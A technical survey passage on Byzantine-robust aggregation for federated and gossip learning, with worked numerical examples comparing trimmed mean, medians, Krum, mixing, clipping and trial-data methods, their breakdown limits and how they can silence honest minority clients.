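Honest clients sometimes disagree more when the gradient $g$ is larger. Gaucher and colleagues allow the spread to be as large as $G^2 + B^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. Their guarantee for gradient descent then requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$. If $B = 1$, adaptive clipping meets this condition when $n$ exceeds $5f$, and the trimmed mean when $n$ exceeds about $9f$. The listed values of $\kappa$ for Krum and the medians are always above 1, so the guarantee does not cover them when $B = 1$.

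### Matching the rule to the system

The trimmed mean is a reasonable default for an operator that can bound $f$, because it takes little computation and its constant falls as attackers become rarer. Adaptive clipping has a better constant, but it is newer and takes several passes. The geometric median suits an operator that cannot bound $f$ or needs to preserve rare entries.

Yue and colleagues call a defender informed if it knows something about the attack, such as the number of attackers, and uninformed otherwise. They warn that an uninformed defender's rule can still depend on an assumption about the attack. Norm clipping, for instance, relies on the assumption that harmful updates have large norms.

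A server can also use trustworthy data of its own to correct clients' updates. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server compute a reference direction from a small vetted dataset, then turn each update towards that direction and rescale it before averaging. They prove convergence under a looser limit on the attackers' share than usual, but the result depends on the vetted data being representative of honest clients' data.

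The operator should also decide how to count clients that send nothing. Blanchard and colleagues' server treats a missing update as a vector of zeros, so $f$ has to cover dropouts as well as attackers. A server that excludes dropouts must check again whether the smaller $n$ still meets the rule's condition.

| System | $n$ and $f$ | Model size | What the server needs to know | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
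| Phones with strong identity checks | Large $n$, $f$ under 1% of $n$ | Any | Usual length of honest updates | Norm clipping |
| Large samples with more attackers | $n > 2f$, preferably above $9f$ | Any | Upper limit on $f$ | Trimmed mean |
| Three or four organisations, or an unknown number of attackers | $n > 2f$ | Any | Nothing about $f$ | Geometric median |
| Few clients with similar data | $n > 2f + 2$ | Small enough to compare all pairs | Upper limit on $f$ | Multi-Krum, keeping at most $n - f$ |
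| Risk of large changes hidden in a few entries | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | Large, if the server can compare all pairs | Upper limit on $f$ | Bulyan |
| The same clients in every round | $n > 3f$, preferably above $5f$ | Any | Upper limit on $f$ and a good starting guess | Clipping with adaptive radius |
| Similar data and attackers who push together | $n$ well above $2f$ | Very large, if the server samples entries | Upper limit on $f$ | DnC |
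| Server with vetted data | $f$ may be larger than other rules allow | Any | A small representative dataset | Alignment with a trusted reference |

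## Keeping the defence accurate when honest participants differ

A robust rule can distort the result even when nobody is attacking, because it limits the influence of outliers, and outliers can be honest. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 for one weight, so the two that send 1 are the outliers. The mean is 0.4, but the median, the geometric median and Krum with $f = 1$ all give 0. The trimmed mean gives 0.33 with $f = 1$ and 0 with $f = 2$.

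### Who loses

More training doesn't restore the two clients' influence. Suppose each of the five values is the weight that suits one client best, and each client's loss is half the squared distance from its own value. The average loss is lowest at 0.4. A server that takes the median of the gradients will instead move the model to 0 and leave it there, because three of the five gradients are zero at that point. Each minority client then has a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.18, while each majority client's loss falls from 0.08 to 0. Most clients are better off than under plain averaging, so the operator may never receive a complaint.

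The minority might be the few hospitals that treat a rare disease, or people who type in a less common language. Parsa and colleagues describe a similar problem in classifiers. After a server removes suspected clients and weights the rest equally, the remaining data may contain few examples of some labels, and the model learns those labels poorly.

An attacker can make this worse without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the same honest client's update, which gives that client's data extra weight. Allouah and colleagues tested this on 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, learning to read handwritten digits from very unevenly divided data. Accuracy was 98% without attackers and 64% when the server used the coordinate-wise median against the mimic attack.

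### Noise and different data

Honest updates differ for two reasons. Each client computes its gradient on a random batch, and another batch would give a slightly different vector. Clients also hold different data, so their gradients would differ even if each used all its examples. Averaging over several rounds reduces the batch noise but not the differences in data.

If all clients draw their data from the same source, Allouah and colleagues note, attackers can do harm only by exploiting the noise. They can shift their updates slightly in the same direction every round. Honest noise tends to cancel over many rounds, but a constant shift adds up. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that rules which look only at the current round cannot reach arbitrary accuracy against such attackers. Their remedy is worker momentum, in which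 each client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the client's new gradient and $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the model barely changes between rounds, averaging multiplies the variance of the noise by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$. The standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value with $\beta = 0.9$ and to 7% with $\beta = 0.99$, so an attacker must stay much closer to the honest clients to avoid detection. The drawback is delay, since with $\beta = 0.99$ the gradients have a weighted mean age of 99 rounds.

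The averaging has to happen before the server combines the updates. Server momentum, as in FedAdam, smooths the result only after the robust rule has been applied to the noisy updates. Worker momentum, like SCAFFOLD, requires clients that take part in more than one round, so a phone that takes part once can only reduce the noise by using a larger batch.

The theory separates the two kinds of spread. With worker momentum and a rule whose robustness constant is $\kappa$, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, give a bound on the average squared gradient that is, up to constants,

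$$\sqrt{\left(\kappa + \frac{1}{n-f}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{Tb}} + \kappa G^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $b$ is the batch size, $T$ is the number of rounds and $G^2$ is an upper bound on the spread caused by differences in participants' data. Running four times as many rounds halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

The bound assumes that the noise has finite variance. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that existing defences struggle when gradients occasionally take extreme values, or have "heavy tails". Their method keeps the momentum but also clips it and normalises the updates.

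### Variance reduction

Another way to remove noise is for a client to compute its gradient accurately once and then estimate only how it changes. When the model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the client updates its estimate $v$ with

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + g(w_t) - g(w_{t-1}),$$

and computes both gradients on the same batch. Much of the noise is the same in both and cancels.

Suppose a client has two examples, with losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$. At $w = 2$, its full gradient is −3. The model moves to $w = 2.3$, where the full gradient is −2.7. A gradient from one randomly chosen example would be either 2.3 or −7.7. But each example's gradient has changed by 0.3, so the client can pick either one, add its change to the old full gradient, and get −3 + 0.3 = −2.7. In a neural network, the examples' gradients change by different amounts, so the noise cancels only partly. The errors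 accumulate, and the client has to recompute the full gradient occasionally.

Variance reduction has performed less well in deep learning than theory suggests. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, describe its convergence in deep learning as moderate and note that it is prone to overfitting. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation in heart recordings from five hospitals, and scored it by the square root of sensitivity times specificity. With no attackers, a Byzantine-robust method based on variance reduction scored 0.01, while ordinary training with Adam scored 0.956. This was one run of comparisons by researchers with a competing method, and better settings might have helped. The result is still a reason for operators to test variance reduction without attackers before relying on it.

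### Reinforcement learning

Noise is a particular problem in federated reinforcement learning, where several agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, learn a task by trial and error and share their gradients. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, and the policy gradient shows how to change those probabilities to earn more reward. The agent has to estimate this gradient from episodes that depend on chance, so the estimate is noisy.

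Suppose an agent picks action A or B with equal probability, and A earns 11 while B earns 10. For a simple policy with one weight, the basic estimate of the gradient is half the reward after A and minus half the reward after B, so it is either 5.5 or −5. The true gradient is 0.25, and the estimate's standard deviation is 21 times as large. An agent would need to average 441 episodes to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. A Byzantine agent that always sends −5 would therefore look normal in any single round. Subtracting the average reward of 10.5 from each reward first removes all the noise here, but much of it remains in longer tasks with random outcomes.

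Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) apply variance reduction to this problem in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*. Each agent averages its gradient over a large batch of episodes. The server filters out suspicious gradients and averages the rest. It then takes several steps, using a few episodes of its own to estimate how the gradient has changed since the agents reported. The new policy produces different episodes from the old one, so the server reweights each episode by the ratio of its probability under the old policy to its probability under the new one.

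The method tolerates any number of Byzantine agents below half, and Fan and colleagues prove that learning needs fewer episodes per agent as more agents join. But the server must be able to run the task itself, for example in a simulator. The agents also all practise the same task, so the proof covers noise but not agents that face different conditions.

### Bucketing

When honest participants hold different data, the server can mix the updates before applying a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* proposed mixing them at random. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of at most $s$, and passes each bucket's average to the rule.

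With the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and $s = 2$, the server gets two pairs and one value on its own. In a fifth of shuffles the two 1s form a pair, and the median of the bucket means is 0. In the rest it is 0.5. Over many rounds the median therefore averages 0.4, which happens to equal the honest mean.

But one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so buckets of two can reduce the breakdown point from one half to one quarter, as Wang and colleagues point out. With 20 clients in ten buckets, five attackers land in separate buckets in 52% of shuffles and spoil half the buckets. This fits their experiment with 20 clients, where rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, although the same rules without bucketing tolerated at least six.

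### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues use nearest-neighbour mixing instead of the random shuffle. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the averages.

In the five-client example with $f = 1$, each update is replaced by the average of itself and its three nearest neighbours. Each 0 is averaged with the other two 0s and one of the 1s, so it becomes 0.25. Each 1 is averaged with the other 1 and two of the 0s, so it becomes 0.5. The median of the five new values is 0.25, which reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.15.

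Mixing also works against an obvious attacker. If a sixth client sends 100, each honest client's five nearest updates are the five honest ones, so all five honest values become 0.4. The attacker's value becomes 20.4, and the median of the six values is 0.4.

The server should not set $f$ higher than necessary. With $f = 2$ and the original five clients, each 0 is averaged only with the other 0s and stays at 0, while the 1s become 0.67. The median is again 0, so the minority has no effect on the result.

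Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing turns a robustness constant of $\kappa$ into at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

With 100 clients and one attacker, this lowers the median's constant from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten attackers the bound is 5.4, slightly worse than the median's own 5.1, so the proof promises an improvement only when attackers are rare. For the trimmed mean it promises none. In experiments, however, mixing helped every rule. This table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks in the 17-client digit test:

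| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Even the best combination is 19 points less accurate than training without attackers. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, and an operator would need trustworthy test data to know when to stop.

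Mixing stops working when clients differ too much. Wang and colleagues divided training data among 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and varied how much of the data they first sorted by label. Mixing helped when they sorted up to 60% of the data, but the rules that used it failed above 80%. At that level, honest clients' updates were often further from one another than from the attackers' updates, so their neighbours included false updates.

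Mixing, like Krum, compares every pair of updates, which takes a lot of computation for large groups. *Efficient Federated Learning Against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It scales every gradient to the same length and takes a weighted mean, so no client can dominate the result by sending a long vector. But the scaling also discards useful information, because a client whose data the model already fits well has as much influence as one whose data it fits badly.

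### The limit that no algorithm can beat

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. To show how much, Allouah and colleagues bound the spread of the honest gradients, as in the previous section, by $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \bar g \rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is their average and each client computes its gradient on all its data. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ the disagreement that grows with the gradient.

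Earlier theory mostly used $G$ alone, which doesn't cover even simple regression. In the paper's example, one client's gradient is $w$ and the other's is always 0. The spread is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once $w$ is large enough. But the spread always equals the square of the average gradient, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ describe it exactly.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the Byzantine share reaches

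$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$ and one sixth when $B = 2$. The proof uses the fact that some honest clients may have almost no influence on the part of the model under attack. Suppose ten hospitals train a model in which one weight matters only for a rare disease. Four hospitals have no patients with the disease, so their gradients for this weight are zero. Three send gradients as if the best value were 0, and three as if it were 10. The server cannot tell which three are the attackers, just as it could not if half of all clients were Byzantine, even though attackers make up only 30% of the hospitals.

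The formula gives the same figure. Among the seven honest hospitals, three have the same gradient and four have a gradient of zero, so the spread is 4/3 times the squared average. Therefore $B^2 = 4/3$ and the breakdown point is exactly 3/10.

Below the breakdown point, there is still a floor under the error. For any algorithm, there are honest losses that satisfy the bound and leave the model with a squared gradient of at least

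$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

The table gives the corresponding gradient length for 100 clients.

| | $f=10$ | $f=20$ | $f=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B=0$ | $0.18G$ | $0.29G$ | $0.43G$ |
| $B=1$ | $0.19G$ | $0.35G$ | $0.87G$ |
| $B=2$ | $0.25G$ | no guarantee | no guarantee |

With $B = 0$ and $f = 10$, the guarantee for the trimmed mean in the previous section was $1.8G$, about ten times the floor. A better rule or a better proof could close some of that gap, but no algorithm can get below the floor in every case, however long it trains.

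Experiments also show defences failing when attackers make up well under half of the participants. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers, which reversed the sign of their gradients. All four rules they tested, each with mixing, failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the total. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$, although another rule might tolerate more attackers in the same experiment.

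Differences in data may also slow training. In their guarantee for robust gradient descent, the rate of progress contains the factor $1 - \kappa B^2$. If $\kappa B^2$ is 0.5, the bound requires about twice as many rounds. They also saw a slowdown in experiments, but it is not known whether every robust method must have one.

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that tight values of $G$ and $B$ are hard to find, and they estimated them with a heuristic. An operator could estimate them roughly by running a pilot with trusted participants and comparing the spread of their gradients with the size of the average gradient at several stages of training. If $B$ appears to be near 2, it is unrealistic to plan on withstanding 20% attackers, whichever aggregation rule the server uses.

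### A hard cutoff

Several methods published in 2026 try to get closer to the floor. Wang and colleagues start from a weakness of centred clipping, which shortens an outlier's pull but never removes it. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 and an attacker sends 100. With a clipping radius of 2, the attacker always pulls with a force of 2, and repeated passes settle at 0.8 instead of 0.4. Their truncated-quadratic rule ignores any update beyond the radius. It replaces the current guess $v$ with

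$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\ \lVert x_i - v\rVert \le \tau} (x_i - v),$$

where $\tau$ is the radius, and repeats. Starting from the median, 0.5, it settles at 0.4.

If the radius is too small, the rule excludes honest minorities completely. The server calculates the radius from an assumed number of attackers and median-based estimates of the honest mean and spread. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median distance from the median is 0, so the estimated spread is 0. A server that starts from the median then gets a radius of 0 and never counts the 1s. If it starts from the mean and assumes one attacker, the radius is 0.8, which includes everyone, and the result stays at 0.4. A large model has many entries from which to estimate the spread, so a radius of exactly 0 is unlikely, but entries that matter only to a minority still add nothing to the estimated spread.

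In the tests on handwritten digits, with half the data sorted by label, the new rule's lowest accuracy across six types of attack was 95.0% with five attackers among 20 clients and 91.5% with seven. The coordinate-wise median's lowest accuracy was 88.1% with five attackers and 57.8% with seven. The clipping rule's was 9.8% in both cases, no better than guessing. With six attackers and 70% of the data sorted, the new rule's lowest accuracy was 92.1%, and no other rule's exceeded 10.3%.

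Much of this lead comes from attacks with large vectors. Wang and colleagues designed one attack's vectors to be longer than honest updates, and a hard cutoff removes such vectors very well. Against an attack that stays within the honest spread, the clipping rule did slightly better than theirs, with 94.3% against 91.5% for seven attackers. Their proven constant is also no improvement on the trimmed mean's, at 1.0 compared with 0.84 when $n = 100$ and $f = 10$.

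### Learned weights

FedLAW, a method by Parsa and colleagues, learns the clients' weights in the average along with the model, choosing both to minimise the weighted loss. The weights must sum to 1, none may exceed a cap $t$, and at most $s$ clients may have a weight above zero. An operator who expects $f$ attackers would set $s = n - f$.

Each update takes two exchanges between the server and the clients. Clients first send their gradients, and the server takes a trial step with the current weights. It sends them the trial model, and they return their losses and gradients on it. The server raises a client's weight if the client's original gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new ones, and lowers it according to the loss the client reports. It then keeps the $s$ largest weights and adjusts them to respect the cap. Parsa and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for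 the extra communication.

FedLAW's tests used 200 clients, up to 40% of them attackers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 70.5% accuracy when 40% of clients swapped labels and the data was moderately uneven. The next-best rule, Bulyan, reached 62.2%. When the data was very uneven and 40% of clients reversed their gradients, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. Bulyan's guarantee requires at least 323 clients when 80 are attackers, far more than the 200 used here, so it did not apply in these comparisons.

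Parsa and colleagues present learned weights as a way to stop the model from neglecting some labels. This only works if the cap is low, because the method minimises the weighted loss, which favours clients whose loss is already small. In the five-client example with four clients allowed and a cap of ¼, the server gets the lowest loss by choosing the three 0s and one of the 1s, which gives a model of 0.25. With a cap of ⅓, it can reduce the loss to zero by putting all the weight on the three 0s, which leaves the two minority clients with no influence.

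### Trial data on the server

Like Xiao and colleagues, Molodtsov and colleagues give the server a small dataset of its own. For each gradient $g_i$, their method Bant calculates how much a step along it would reduce the loss on this trial data, and weights clients in proportion to the reduction:

$$\omega_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\omega_i + \beta\,\frac{\max(0,\ \hat f(w) - \hat f(w - \gamma g_i))}{\sum_j \max(0,\ \hat f(w) - \hat f(w - \gamma g_j))}.$$

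Here $\hat f$ is the loss on the trial data, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weights change. Keeping part of the old weight protects honest clients that draw an unlucky batch. The server skips any gradient that would raise the trial loss in the current round.

Bant needs only one honest participant, and the server can be that participant. In the heart-recording test, the server used 100 recordings from a public dataset. When three of the five hospitals sent random gradients, Bant scored 0.948, almost the same as its 0.953 without attackers. Centred clipping with mixing scored 0.562, as expected, because it needs an honest majority. When only two hospitals attacked and kept their updates within the spread of the honest ones, Bant scored 0.947 and centred clipping with mixing scored 0.876.

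The F1 score, which penalises false alarms more when the disease is rare, fell further, from 0.830 without attackers to 0.676 when four of the five hospitals used inner product manipulation. The proof for Bant also applies only to convex losses and fairly similar clients, with the equivalent of $B^2$ no higher than 1/12. A variant called AutoBant, which searches for the best weights in every round, extends the guarantee to the non-convex losses of neural networks.

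Unrepresentative trial data can bring back the original problem. Suppose the model in the five-client example is at 0.2, and the trial data resembles only the majority's data, for which the best value is 0. With a step size of 0.1, a minority client's gradient would move the model to 0.28 and raise the trial loss from 0.020 to 0.039, so the server would skip that gradient as if it came from an attacker. If the trial data contains both kinds of example in the right proportions, the same step lowers the loss and the client keeps its influence. The operator therefore has to collect trial data from every group the model is meant to serve, including those with only a few participants.

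## Protecting gossip when every peer must defend itself

The defences described so far rely on a trusted server that sees every update. In a gossip network, each honest peer has to run its own defence, using only the models its neighbours send. A peer with seven neighbours can have four attackers among them, even when attackers are rare across the network. Honest peers also hold different models during training, so a peer that filters its neighbours' models too strictly may never reach agreement with them.

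### Telling each neighbour something different

A Byzantine peer can send a different model to each neighbour, which is called equivocation. Suppose two honest peers both hold 2 and share a Byzantine neighbour, which sends 5 to one and −1 to the other. With plain averaging, the first peer moves to 3 and the second to 1, so they no longer agree, although their mean is still 2.

Equivocation also limits what any defence can do. Suppose three peers are all linked to one another. Peer 1 holds 0, peer 2 holds 10, and peer 3 is Byzantine, telling peer 1 that it holds 0 and peer 2 that it holds 10. Peer 1 cannot tell which neighbour is lying. If peer 2 is the liar, the two honest peers already agree on 0 and peer 1 should stay there. If peer 3 is the liar, peer 1 should move towards 5. A rule that never disturbs honest peers who already agree must keep peer 1 at 0 and, by the same reasoning, peer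 2 at 10. The honest peers therefore cannot reach agreement, much like the two lieutenants in Lamport's Byzantine generals problem. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, apply this argument to three large groups of peers to show how many attackers a network can tolerate.

### One defended step

Suppose a peer holds 2.0 and receives 1.8, 2.3 and 10 from its neighbours. If it averages all four values with equal weight, its new value is about 4.03, although the three honest values average 2.03.

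A peer that clips first subtracts its own value, 2, from each value it receives, which gives differences of −0.2, 0.3 and 8. With a limit of 0.5, it keeps the first two and reduces the third, which comes from the liar, to 0.5, as it would any larger difference. The differences now add up to 0.6, and the peer moves by a quarter of that, 0.15, to 2.15.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write the step as

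$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau_i}{\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert}\right)(x_j - x_i),$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that peer $i$ gives to neighbour $j$ in the mixing matrix and $\tau_i$ is the limit. This is centred clipping with the peer's own model as the reference.

The limit is hard to choose. Suppose the three honest peers have all reached 2.0, and the liar is a neighbour of each. With a fixed limit of 0.5, the liar can move all of them up by 0.125 every round, so after eight rounds they hold 3.0. The limit therefore has to shrink as honest peers come to agree. The proof by He and colleagues uses a limit calculated from the honest neighbours' differences alone. In the example this limit is 0.36, but the peer can't calculate it without knowing which neighbours are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this breaks the basic assumption that peers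 don't know who is Byzantine. He and colleagues also proposed a limit that a peer can compute, but their proof doesn't cover it.

In an older approach, *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), each peer takes a trimmed mean that always keeps its own value, then takes a gradient step. It trims $b$ values at each end, where $b$ is the number of Byzantine peers it must withstand. With $b = 1$, the peer in the example discards 1.8 and 10 and averages 2.0 with 2.3. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, Yang and Bajwa prove that honest peers reach agreement and approach the best model as their datasets grow. The proof requires all peers to draw their data from the same source.

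Nearest-neighbour averaging discards the models furthest from the peer's own. It works like nearest-neighbour mixing on a server, except that each peer does it only for itself. In the example, the peer drops 10 and averages the other three values.

| Rule | Treatment of the false 10 | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Counts it in full | 4.03 |
| Clipping with a limit of 0.5 | Counts it as 2.5 | 2.15 |
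| Trimmed mean, $b = 1$ | Drops it, and drops 1.8 too | 2.15 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | Drops it | 2.03 |

Nearest-neighbour averaging does best here because the false value is so obvious. If the malicious neighbour sent 2.29 instead, the peer would drop the honest 2.3 and keep the false value. That would hardly affect this step, but the peer would have excluded an honest neighbour.

In Yang and Ghaderi's Remove-Then-Clip (2024), a peer first removes the neighbours whose models are furthest from its own, then clips its differences from those that remain. Removal deals with a false value that is far off, such as 10, and clipping limits the influence of a malicious peer that stays close enough to avoid removal. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui note in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) that a peer can compute this clipping limit, unlike the one in the ClippedGossip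 proof. The guarantee still depends on how well the honest peers are connected to one another without the Byzantine peers.

### Attackers at a bottleneck

The position of an attacker can matter more than the number of attackers. He et al. demonstrate this with a dumbbell-shaped network, in which a single link joins two fully connected groups. One Byzantine peer also has one link to each group.

Suppose each group has ten honest peers, and everyone in group A holds 0. In the first case, group B also holds 0, and the Byzantine peer poses as the gateway to a third group whose members all hold 1. The true mean is 0. In the second case, group B holds 1, and the Byzantine peer poses as the gateway to a group that holds 0. The true mean is 0.5. In both cases, group A receives 0 from one outside group and 1 from another, so it cannot tell the cases apart. Any estimate it computes is wrong by at least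 0.25 in one of them, even though the attacker is only one of 21 peers and has two of the network's 93 links.

He and colleagues therefore measure an attacker's power by the weight honest peers give its links. One Byzantine peer linked to everyone can do great harm, while many may do little if honest peers give their links almost no weight. In their tests, ClippedGossip's final error grew almost in proportion to $\delta/p^2$, where $\delta$ is the largest Byzantine weight at any honest peer and $p$ is the spectral gap of the honest part of the network. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when few links were Byzantine and the network was well connected.

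When few links connect two groups of peers, a defence can block honest updates even without an attacker. Suppose everyone in group A holds 0 and everyone in group B holds 1. The peer in group A with the link to group B receives nine 0s and a 1. It cannot tell the honest 1 from an attack, and the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ discards it as the highest value, so the two groups never learn from each other.

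Yang and Bajwa exclude these networks by assumption. Their proof requires that deleting all the Byzantine peers and up to $b$ more incoming links at each honest peer still leaves a group of at least $b + 1$ peers that can reach everyone else. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this stops $b$ attackers from isolating any group of honest peers. Yang and Bajwa knew of no efficient way to check the condition, but found that random networks often meet it if every peer has more than $2b$ neighbours.

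### How many liars can a network survive?

Gaucher and colleagues give a limit for every defence, based on the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the honest part of the network, which is low when that part is easy to split. $\mu_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each honest peer's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link between honest peers. For a ring of ten, $\mu_2$ is 0.38. Dividing this by three gives the spectral gap of 0.13 calculated earlier, when each link had a weight of one third.

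Let $b$ now be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest peer has. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee to bring honest peers closer to their true mean on all networks with a given $\mu_2$ if

$$2b \ge \mu_2.$$

If every peer is linked to every other, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest peers. Honest peers must then outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one, so the usual limit applies: fewer than a third of peers can be Byzantine. On sparse networks the limit is much stricter. Extra honest neighbours don't necessarily help, because they may all be on the same side of a bottleneck.

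To see which defences come close to this limit, they put existing ones into a common form. Each peer calculates its differences from its neighbours and passes them, with their weights, to a function $F$ that estimates the sum of the honest ones:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \eta\, F\big((w_{ij},\, x_i - x_j)_{j}\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link and $\eta$ is a step size. Working with differences matters on sparse networks because a peer that replaces its model with a robust average of its neighbours' models can end up with a biased estimate of the overall mean, as peers in a line did earlier when each took a plain average.

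The function must satisfy

$$\Big\lVert F - \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j \Big\rVert^2 \le \rho\, b \sum_{j \in S} w_j \lVert z_j\rVert^2$$

for every set $S$ of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most $b$, where $z_j$ is the difference from neighbour $j$ and $\rho$ is a constant. This resembles the definition of robustness for servers, but the error may grow with the size of the differences instead of their spread. Any such function gives a working defence if $2\rho b < \mu_2$, so a rule with $\rho = 1$ would match the limit exactly. A clipping limit chosen with knowledge of who is honest achieves this. It is not known whether a practical rule can.

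The practical rule they propose, CS+, has $\rho = 2$. It clips every difference to the length of the $2b$-th largest, the same radius that the adaptive clipping rule uses on a server. In the example with the false 10 and $b = 1$, the second-largest difference is 0.3, so the peer treats 10 as 2.3 and moves to 2.1. Once all honest peers agree, only the Byzantine neighbours differ from them, so the $2b$-th largest difference is zero and the Byzantine neighbours can't move any honest peer.

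The trimming rule GTS drops the $b$ largest differences and adds up the rest. It has $\rho = 4$ and is the same as nearest-neighbour averaging when all peers are linked to each other with equal weights. This table gives the largest number of Byzantine neighbours per honest peer that each condition allows.

| Honest part of the network | $\mu_2$ | Limit for any rule | CS+ | GTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
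| 20 peers, all linked | 20 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of 13, each peer linked to 8 in the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of 10 joined by one link | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every peer in the last network has at least nine honest neighbours, yet the network's $\mu_2$ is lower than the ring's. A particular network may survive more attackers than the table suggests, since the proof shows only that some network with the same $\mu_2$ fails. The value of $\mu_2$ depends on where the attackers are, which the operator doesn't know, so the safest approach is to calculate it for the worst positions they could take.

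Older guarantees are weaker than that of CS+, which holds when up to a fifth of peers are Byzantine, whatever the network's size. A method by Wu and colleagues becomes less robust as the network grows. With 100 honest peers, all connected to one another, its guarantee holds only if at most about 1% of peers are Byzantine.

The usual link weights, based on the larger of the two peers' neighbour counts, are safe here. A lying peer can understate its own count, but its weight at an honest peer with n neighbours never exceeds 1/(n + 1).

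Repeated averaging brings the honest peers closer together but lets attackers shift the value they agree on. With 20 honest peers and one attacker, all connected to each other, the theory for CS+ guarantees that one step cuts the average squared distance from the true mean to a fifth or less. If the peers continue until they agree exactly, the theory guarantees only that the squared error is at most 1.25 times the initial spread. In training, several averaging steps between gradient steps still improve the guarantee because they keep the honest models close together, but each averaging step requires another round of messages.

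If honest peers wait for every neighbour, an attacker can also stop the network by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues suggest that each peer proceed once it has heard from all but $b$ of its neighbours. This doubles $\rho$ in their proof, so the share of Byzantine peers that CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate in a fully connected network falls from one fifth to one ninth.

To test the rules, they designed an attack that targets the network's weakest point. Gossip erases some patterns of disagreement more slowly than others, and the slowest is usually disagreement between the two halves of the network that are most weakly connected to each other. The attackers use equivocation to reinforce this pattern, pushing one half up and the other down. In Dissensus, an earlier attack by He and colleagues, the attackers push each honest peer further away from its neighbours but plan only one step ahead.

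The network in the second row of the table learned to recognise handwritten digits under these attacks, with 1 to 11 Byzantine neighbours per honest peer. The new attack harmed ClippedGossip and GTS more than Dissensus did, while CS+ remained robust. The team trained only once per setting, but also ran a simpler averaging test with six random seeds. They conclude that the rules rank as the theory predicts.

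### Random pulls

Most of these conditions require dense networks, because attackers may gather around one honest peer and stay there. Choosing new partners at random every round spreads the attackers out. In Epidemic Learning, peers push their models to random recipients, so a Byzantine peer could ignore the rules and push to everyone. El Mrini and colleagues adapt it so that each peer instead requests models from $s$ random others, and an attacker can reply only when asked.

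Each peer uses a robust rule to combine the models it receives with its own, and the rule has to withstand the worst draw any honest peer gets during the whole run. With 100 peers, ten of them Byzantine, a peer that samples $s = 15$ others draws 1.5 attackers on average. But the 90 honest peers draw 200 times each, so some draws will probably include more, and El Mrini and colleagues calculate that the rule should withstand seven. Seven of the 16 models a peer combines, or 44%, may therefore be malicious, although only 10% of peers are.

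The method still reached very high accuracy on handwritten digits in this setting. On small photographs, with 20 peers and three attackers, it came close to 75% accuracy when each peer pulled six models per round. Pulling from all 19 others increased the messages per round from 120 to 380 without improving accuracy. With the same number of links, the method was more robust than defences on fixed networks, especially for the worst-off honest peer.

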